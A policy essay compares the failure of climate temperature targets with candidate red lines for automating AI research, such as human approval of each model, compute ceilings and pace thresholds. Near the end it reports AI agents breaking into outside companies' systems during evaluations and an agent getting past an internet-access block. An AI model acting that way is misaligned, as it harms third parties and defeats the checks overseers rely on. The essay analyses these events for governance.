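The first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than 1850–1900, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). Its annual figures were 1.46°C for 2023, 1.55°C for 2024 and 1.43°C for 2025, each with a margin of error of 0.13°C. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so, was still building. On 6 November the European Union's Copernicus climate service estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that 2026 as a whole would exceed 1.5°C. Long-term warming, which averages out such temporary changes, is roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

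UNEP announced in October 2026 that the world could no longer avoid a sizeable breach of 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for 2100: 2.8°C if governments continue their present policies, 2.6°C if they carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges in full. NDTV reports that the outlook worsened because the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement and scientists had revised past emissions upwards.

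Warming estimates have still fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Cheap solar and wind power explain some of the drop, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the target.

UNEP also changed the path to 1.5°C against which it measures pledges. The old path assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020, and emissions under the pledges for 2035 would exceed it by 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The new path assumes that cuts start in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, gives the gap to the new path as 16 billion tonnes and the gap to a path that stays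 below 2°C as 6 billion. The new path requires emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

UNEP had good reason to change the path, since cuts can no longer start in 2020. But the gap shrank by 9 billion tonnes without any government promising to emit less. Project Syndicate's *Beyond the two-degree target* had predicted that after a failure it would not be enough to champion a looser target such as 2.5 or 3°C. Governments have so far kept the old target but now treat it as a level to return to after missing it, much as Jaeger and Jaeger had recommended for 2°C.

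COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, so even an attempt to reaffirm the existing 1.5°C goal failed. The proposed Antalya Pact reaffirmed the goal while accepting that the world would overshoot it, according to Das (2026) in *COP31 ends with no major deal*. *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected, in a dispute over whether the text should mention the move away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on the reference after many developing countries had accepted the rest of the text.

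Governments adopted 46 narrower decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. But they failed to agree on the programme meant to speed up emissions cuts or on guidance for what pledges should contain. They disagreed about who should do what, which the temperature targets had never settled.

### Why the number did not secure the cuts

No state's emissions alone can push warming past 1.5°C. UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, add roughly 0.1°C to peak warming. A country that produces 1 per cent of those emissions adds about 0.002°C in ten years. China, which produces roughly 30 per cent, adds about 0.06°C, less than half the margin of error in a single year's measurement. When the world passes 1.5°C, every government can truthfully say that without its own emissions the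 world would still have passed it or come very close.

No single date marks the crossing of a temperature target. The Paris Agreement does not define how to measure warming, and scientists usually average over about twenty years so that one hot El Niño year does not count as a crossing. Measurements alone would then confirm a crossing about ten years late. Combining past readings with forecasts gives an earlier answer, but it depends on a model. The 2024 average was above 1.5°C, and governments did not treat this as a breach. That was correct under the usual reading, but it meant the news prompted no response when it was most striking.

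Exceeding the Paris Agreement's temperature targets carries no penalty. The treaty's compliance committee must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced new national targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, and the others faced no sanction. Other countries also imposed no sanction on the United States for leaving the agreement.

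The numbers had more force where they became a duty for one party. The Dutch order applied to a single government, named a percentage and a year, and came from a court that the government was used to obeying. States with no court above them need another way to enforce a limit. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refuses to join loses more than it gains by free riding. The treaty's schedules for cutting production contain many arbitrary percentages and dates, but each applies to a particular country's output, which officials can count every year.

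## Which line could be drawn in the automation of AI research

The Montreal Protocol applies each of its percentages to one country's output, which officials can count. A red line for AI research would similarly need a quantity or an event that a rival government could tie to a particular laboratory.

There are six main candidates. A state could forbid its rival to run AI research without any human researchers, or to train a new model without a person's approval. It could limit the share of code or research that AI systems produce, or draw the line at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress or at a milestone that a company has named for itself. It could also cap the computing power that developers use. The table shows how each candidate scores on the five tests for a usable line, assuming that governments have no inspectors in each other's laboratories.

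| Candidate line | Differs in kind | No close competitor | Crossing is visible | Enough still at stake | Bearable to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human researcher involved | Yes | Partly | No | Only if the response is quick | Yes |
| No new model trained without human approval | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| A share of code or research done by AI | No | No | No | Depends on the figure | Depends on the figure |
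| A sustained doubling of the pace | No | Partly | Late, and only from inside | Yes | Hardly |
| A company's named milestone | Partly | No | Only if announced | Unclear | Hardly |
| A ceiling on computing power | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, but less each year | Depends on the figure |

These scores are judgements, and no candidate line passes every test. The two that clearly differ in kind from the lines next to them are hard to observe. The easiest to observe is a number that doesn't clearly differ in kind from the numbers around it.

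### Zero human researchers

"No human researchers" is as simple as "no nuclears" and "no gas". Nobody has to explain why the limit is zero, but if the limit were ten remaining researchers, people would ask why it is not nine. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this difference when they define a recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D".

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has begun to measure how close it is to that point. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what work the problem required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic said Claude had not reached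 AL5 in any of the work it measured.

A threshold of zero human involvement is ambiguous, because people do several jobs in research and may stop doing them at different times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. Anthropic also described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents designed every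 experiment.

This small project crossed the line if the line forbids research in which no person designs or runs experiments. But if it forbids only research with no human involvement at all, the project was well within it, and a laboratory could stay within it indefinitely by employing one person to choose topics. A line based on Hendrycks's example of thousands of AI systems would not cover small projects like this one, but a government would have to specify how many thousands.

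A rival would also struggle to tell whether the line had been crossed. Satellite pictures show the size of a data centre and its cooling equipment, but these would look the same whether fifty people or none decided what the data centre computed.

### Whether a late line leaves time to respond

The point that stands out most in the automation of AI research, when developers deploy systems that automate it, is also the last one. Abecassis wrote in his essay for MIRI that waiting until then "leaves little margin for error".

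In the original example, harm was spread evenly, so too little harm was left to prevent after a line at 90 to justify a response. Supporters of a line at full automation think the harm is concentrated at the end. Suppose the rival's first 90 points do 20 units of harm to the deterring state, and the last 10 points do 30. If the state tolerates a crossing at 90, it suffers those 30 units, so it is better off with a response that stops the rival at once and does the state only 10 units of harm. With these numbers, a very late line can deter.

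But the state has to notice the crossing, convince itself that it is real, and act. If 70 per cent of the final loss has already happened by then, responding prevents a loss of only 9 and causes the state a loss of 10, so it does better to do nothing. A rival who foresees this has no reason to stop at the line. The response is worthwhile only if it takes effect before two-thirds of the final loss has occurred, or before one-third if it has an even chance of failing. If the loss builds up steadily during a recursion, the response must take effect within the same fraction of the recursion's duration.

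| Length of the recursion | Latest response if it is sure to work | Latest response if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 years | 16 months | 8 months |

Abecassis worries about a recursion that lasts days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect one that lasts months or years. Much of their disagreement about this line is therefore about how fast the recursion would go, and better forecasts could narrow it.

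METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how long detection takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked for about eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's unpublished data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It would be easier to find out whether any people still take part in the research, but a foreign government would have to do so without being invited in. Eleven weeks is already too long for two of the six deadlines in the table and slightly too long for a third.

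The harm may also start earlier than this version of the example assumes. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Its November estimate suggests that this has happened, while people still direct the work. If the last 10 points account for only 8 of the deterring state's total loss of 50, even an instant response at 90 would do that state more harm than it prevented.

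The state could choose an earlier line instead. With harm concentrated at the end, the deterring state loses about 37 if a rival crosses 60 and continues to 100. Responding at 60 is therefore better than never responding if the state thinks the rival is more than about 27 per cent likely to continue to 100, compared with about 50 per cent in the original example. But the state could also wait and respond at 90, when it would be surer of the rival's intentions.

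Suppose the chance that the rival will go on is one-half. If the state responds at 60, it loses 10. If it waits, it loses nothing when the rival stops, and about 17 when the rival goes on and the state halts it exactly at 90. The average loss from waiting is a little over 8, so waiting is better. But this advantage disappears if about a tenth of the final loss occurs before the response works. A late line is therefore better only for a state that can detect a crossing and stop the rival almost immediately.

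### A person's approval for each new model

A government could let developers automate as much research as they like, provided a named person approves each new model before training starts. People could not supervise the work in much finer detail. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's automatic monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, while people reviewed about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week.

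Large training runs are rare enough for people to examine each one. METR identified three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is roughly one a month, so a person could study a written proposal for each, and an inspector could check the signed record.

A developer could comply on paper by having an official sign everything. Anthropic's experience shows how pressure to do this arises. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public service. If machines also become better than people at judging which models to train, the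 developer will see the requirement for a person's signature as arbitrary.

Machines don't seem to have reached that point. Anthropic took 129 moments from January to March 2026 in which a researcher had steered a session in the wrong direction, and asked various Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The figures are uncertain because Claude was judging Claude, but they suggest that a competent person's approval still adds something.

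The approval rule also needs a definition of a new model. Developers extend a model's abilities after its main training, so a series of small unapproved updates could add up to a successor. A size threshold would help, and it could be as arbitrary as the 30-tonne threshold for phosgene, since it would only determine which runs need a signature.

The rule does worse on Abecassis's first condition, that a rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line. A president or chief executive could approve every model on the way to superintelligence. The rule guards against AI systems designing their successors without anybody deciding that they should, which would endanger every country. But it does little about a state that deliberately seeks dominance, which is the danger that leads rivals to consider sabotage. This is also why stopping at the line would be easy to accept,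 since a developer would lose only a few days per model.

### A share of the work

AI's share of the work depends on what a company counts, so a percentage may not be a more exact line than "no humans". Anthropic alone published several very different figures in 2026.

| What Anthropic counted | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added to its main codebase that it can attribute to Claude, May | Over 80% |
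| All code, including scripts and experiments, as its leaders estimate | 90% or more |
| Research and development in which Claude at least collaborates, August | Over 90% |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, August | 26% |
| Research and development that Claude does with no human involvement, August | None |

A red line at 50 per cent would put Anthropic either far past the limit or well short of it, depending on which row is used. An outsider would find it hard to reconcile even the two figures for code. Anthropic considers its figure of over 80 per cent conservative, partly because its method of tracing code to Claude has gaps and partly because the remaining code includes files that other software generated.

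The figure of 26 per cent comes from a more elaborate method. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude studied how people and AI divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had rated more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 and called its list a best first attempt.

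Small choices in such a method can greatly change the result. Suppose a laboratory does 60 one-hour tasks that AI leads and 40 ten-hour tasks that people lead. AI leads 60 per cent of the tasks but only 13 per cent of the hours. A company near a limit could choose whichever count suited it, or have AI split its work into smaller pieces.

The meaning also shifted as journalists reported the figures. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the word in quotation marks, but *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) replaced it with "drives." Readers in another government might reasonably take "drives" to mean that nobody was supervising.

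OpenAI measures its progress differently. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is based on the length of a task rather than AI's share of all the work, so nobody can convert OpenAI's result into a figure on Anthropic's index. Chinese developers would add further definitions.

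The share that Claude leads also rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, or about four points a month. Even if both governments used the same definition, the share would pass a limit of 30 or 40 per cent within months, and neither number stands out from those around it.

### A doubling of the pace

A line at a doubled pace of progress has some natural prominence because two is the simplest multiple. It also tracks the danger more closely than a line based on the share of research work done by AI, since rivals fear how fast a laboratory advances rather than how it divides its tasks. Anthropic's safety policy already uses such a threshold, for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

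In November 2026 even people with unusual access could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On the 9th the company published a technical description of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On the 10th, in documents for its share sale, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second where the company expects its research to go.

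Other assessments put the crossing earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

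Within a company, a disagreement about whether a project has crossed the limit affects when the company writes a report or adds a safeguard. Between rival states, it could lead one government to sabotage a project that the other believed was within the limit.

One difficulty is that "pace" can be measured in several ways. In October, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. In the spring, the typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate of the gain in output was about 4 times. METR estimates that the models' test scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

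These figures are less contradictory than they look. If writing code took 60 per cent of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, the whole job would take 47.5 per cent as long, so the researcher would work only about twice as fast. Kwa (2026) uses standard economic models to infer from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. Research may speed up less than the researchers do, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* also distinguishes speeding up labour from speeding up research.

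METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence and listed reasons to doubt its own measure. The test scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier rate used as the baseline may have been unusually low.

The pace of AI progress can also double for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. If the red line were a doubled pace, a developer could therefore be punished for finding a better training method.

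A government that wanted to count only AI's contribution would have to separate it from other causes of acceleration. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. The pace rose by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling. If the pace instead rose to 2.8 times the old rate, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4. The evidence therefore does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the line.

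Outsiders would know even less. According to thezvi, the speed-up is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Progress across the public models alone could be explained by one jump followed by a steady rate. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". A state trying to prove to its rival that its laboratories had not crossed this line would face the same problem, because the proof could help the rival speed up.

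Stopping would also be hard to accept. If the leading laboratories are already close to doubling their pace of research, the line would require them to slow down or stop, and each would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

### A milestone that a company names

OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI believes it is "making strong progress" towards this goal. A government could adopt the term "automated AI researcher" as its red line. The advantage would be that people in the industry, the press and foreign ministries have all heard the term and the date attached to it.

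But OpenAI chose the term and decides what counts as achieving it. It judged by its own measurements that it had reached the "intern" stage, and it could declare the next stage early to impress investors or late to avoid attention. Other developers use other terms. Anthropic writes of "recursive self-improvement" and also uses AL5 to describe full automation. A state that made OpenAI's milestone its red line would have to decide what counted as an equivalent achievement at Anthropic or a Chinese company.

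Companies announce milestones now because the announcements attract money and staff. If an announcement could provoke sabotage, they would have a strong reason to stay silent or call the achievement something else. Some disclosure might continue, since American law punishes companies that mislead investors, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold in a filing covered by that law. But the law does not bind a state laboratory or a foreign company that sells no shares in the United States.

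The milestone is also the goal that OpenAI's owners have paid it to reach, so a red line there would require the company to stop just before the achievement it has promised for years.

### A ceiling on computing power

Several governments already write arbitrary thresholds for computing power into law, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's dangers.

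California's 2025 law requires developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. President Biden had used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The number was familiar enough for lawmakers to reuse after the order was gone, much as old provincial boundaries have become international borders.

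A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 sets much lower thresholds. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². All these figures are powers of ten, which makes them easier to remember than the numbers between them, but several powers of ten are now candidates for the line. The European and Californian figures also differ by a factor of ten, a much larger gap than that between 1.5°C and 2°C.

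A developer who exceeds a legal threshold only takes on some extra duties, mainly paperwork, and none of these thresholds has yet had to work as a limit. If the same threshold were a red line, exceeding it would be grounds for sabotage. Nobody fears a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations noticeably more than one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶, so a state threatening sabotage would need both sides to have accepted the number beforehand.

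Hendrycks and Khoja stress that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily hide them underground. Anthropic calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both are right, because outsiders can see a data centre without seeing what it computes. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 7 hours, 10²⁵ in 3 days and 10²⁶ in a month. Satellite images could not show whether a run lasted a legal three days or a forbidden thirty, because the same centre may serve customers the rest of the time.

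Limiting hardware avoids this difficulty. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed below the hardware limit could hardly break the training limit. A rival could use satellites to spot a large data centre under construction, but 16 chips would fit in a small room, so finding small clusters would require chip sales records and inspections.

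A fixed limit on computing power also weakens with time, because developers learn to do more with the same amount. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Developers could then train a dangerous model within the same limit that had once ruled it out.

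Governments could lower the ceiling on a schedule, as the Montreal Protocol does for ozone-depleting chemicals. But the estimated halving time ranges from five to fourteen months, so the right reduction over two years could be anywhere from threefold to twenty-eightfold. If automated research made methods improve twice as fast, the tenfold drift would take about 13 months instead of 27.

There is already evidence that AI progress can accelerate despite a limit on training. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power it used for training, so a rule that held this growth to its earlier rate would not have prevented the acceleration. The research also depends on running tens of thousands of agents at once, which a limit on any single training run would not affect. A limit on a country's total computing capacity would restrain both,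 but it would also restrict the many ordinary services that use the same machines.

The burden of a ceiling would depend on its height and on which state is ahead. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would fall below OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ to train by outside estimates, so the leading companies would have to give up the scale at which they have worked for years. A ceiling just above the largest current training run would restrict the leader little at first, but the other side would see it as an attempt to preserve the leader's advantage. The United States and China would therefore prefer different ceilings, even if both wanted one.

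### Two thresholds with different consequences

The candidate lines have different weaknesses, so states could combine two of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban on chemical weapons with tonnage thresholds that determine which plants must accept inspectors. Similarly, an agreement on AI research could forbid training new models without human approval and use a computing power threshold to determine which data centres must open their records.

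The computing threshold would come early, leaving the deterring state time to act. Its arbitrariness would matter less because crossing it would bring an inspection rather than an attack. The prohibition would rest on a difference in kind, and inspectors could look for the signed approvals. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for something similar. They write that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to be a workable line, mutual inspection could still help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

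Under the combination, a state could still reach dominance by approving each step, so governments that feared this would want a ceiling as well. The combination also raises questions that neither a number nor a principle answers. Anthropic writes that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A red line has to specify these things too if the two sides disagree about whether an approval was genuine.

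Inspection needs the rival's consent, and even a friendly nonprofit had to accept heavy redactions at Anthropic. If the rival refused inspectors, a government would have to rely on satellites, spies and records of chip sales. Of the six candidate lines, only computing capacity leaves much of a trace in all three. The government would then have to decide how many of the rival's data centres it could tolerate, without knowing which were used for AI research and which for answering customers' questions.

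## How a line for AI research could become a shared expectation

No candidate line for AI research stands out as the river did on Schelling's map of two armies, but people can make one stand out. In his games, players chose the letter R after one of them proposed it, and they accepted a split of $11 and $5 after a mediator suggested it. In real cases, oil-royalty negotiators copied the equal shares of earlier agreements, and the rule against using nuclear weapons grew stronger as successive wars ended without their use. Since 2024, scientists, governments and companies have tried something like each of these methods for AI.

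### The Beijing proposal

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines. The first would forbid any system that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems at least as capable as itself.

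Their line is stricter than a rule that a person must approve each new model. The words "and assistance" require people to take part in the work, so approval alone would not be enough. The line also covers what a system is *able* to do, so it would forbid a laboratory from having a system that could improve itself alone, even if nobody ever let it. A foreign government would find that ability even harder to observe than its use.

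For enforcement, they wanted governments to register large training runs. An international audit would determine whether a country's rules met a shared standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. This resembles the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol more than a threat of sabotage.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". IDAIS held further dialogues in Venice later that year and in Shanghai in July 2025, but neither China nor the United States has adopted the line.

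In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil society groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including Hendrycks and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

The organisers list ten examples of possible lines and endorse none of them, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. One example, adapted from the Beijing proposal, would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation. The word "significantly" brings back the question of degree that the Beijing scientists had avoided, and the new wording no longer requires human assistance as well as authorisation. Such changes matter because repetition can make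 a line familiar only if its content stays the same.

A deadline can also be prominent, but it fixes only when to agree, not what to agree on. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. In Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published days before the Geneva meeting, campaigners were still asking for red lines and recalled warning after the Indian summit that AI governance was drifting into a void.

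Governments had reached no such agreement by late November. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Secretary-General asked for safeguards by a date about eleven months after the campaigners' deadline. He had also wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva instead agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. After several missed dates, a government has less reason to expect others to take the next one seriously.

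### Go-betweens

The mediator in Schelling's lost-money game succeeded with a single suggestion, and it was a number the players could write down.

The scientists' dialogues are the nearest equivalent in AI. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met unofficially, and credits Pugwash with influencing the nuclear test ban and several other treaties. The governments had their own reasons to sign, so it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed.

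Several governments acted as go-betweens in 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November President Macron of France persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to sign a text supporting independent evaluations, incident reports and ways to shut models down. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

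Both initiatives concern testing and disclosure. They could help governments see what happens inside laboratories, which a red line would require, but neither gives the United States and China a specific place to draw one.

### The precedent of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Xi's public agreement as an encouraging sign. The promise required little sacrifice, since neither government had announced any wish to let AI launch nuclear weapons. But the ban on poison gas also began with a promise that required little sacrifice, made at The Hague in 1899.

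Two years later the idea spread from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

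The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", which covers military decisions without singling them out. The agreement also did not make the United States more supportive of binding rules. Two days after the summit, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended without binding rules, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

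A rule that a person must approve each new AI model would extend to research the principle that some decisions belong to people. Officials in both capitals have already accepted that principle, so they could explain such a rule more easily than a limit of 10²⁵ operations. The analogy to a nuclear launch is weakest on how often and where decisions are made, because a launch is a single decision inside a military chain of command, whereas AI research consists of many small decisions inside companies.

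### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 meeting in Washington to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's statement called the new talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). By the Shenzhen meeting, the two leaders still had no shared definition of superintelligence. Trump said they had discussed it with great interest but had not gone into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026).

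In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

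This modest channel could do more to establish a red line than summit statements, because officials have to decide what counts as a serious incident when they use it. Suppose the United States reported every case in which an AI agent broke out of a test environment. China would learn where American officials draw the line and could start reporting the same kind of event. After a few warnings in each direction, both countries would have a working threshold without formally negotiating one. Mistakes would do little harm, since an unnecessary warning only wastes an official's time.

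But an alert channel is for accidents. A company that automates its research on purpose, and succeeds, has no incident to report.

### Restraint as a proposal

A state can also propose a limit through its conduct. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had by then stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time, without a formal agreement or the right to inspect each other. Each held back at least partly because it expected the other to resume if it did. Schelling suggested that much arms control might come about in this way, with one side holding back and continuing to do so only if the other does something comparable.

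This works only if the other side sees what the first side is doing and understands why. Otherwise it cannot tell what a fair return would be. Schelling also thought a halt to all nuclear tests would last longer than a selective one, because two governments deciding separately which sizes and altitudes to forbid would probably choose different ones.

The AI companies' pauses in 2026 meet few of these conditions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, suspended outside hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security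 efforts* (2026).

In September another OpenAI agent got past a block on internet access. The company announced a much wider halt, covering the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The pauses were real sacrifices, and they show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks. But they were prompted by a security failure, not by how much research AI was doing, so any precedent they set is for stopping when a company's agents escape. Neither company made its pause conditional on a competitor's, the two stopped different things, and outsiders could not check either pause. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its pause did not halt its progress.

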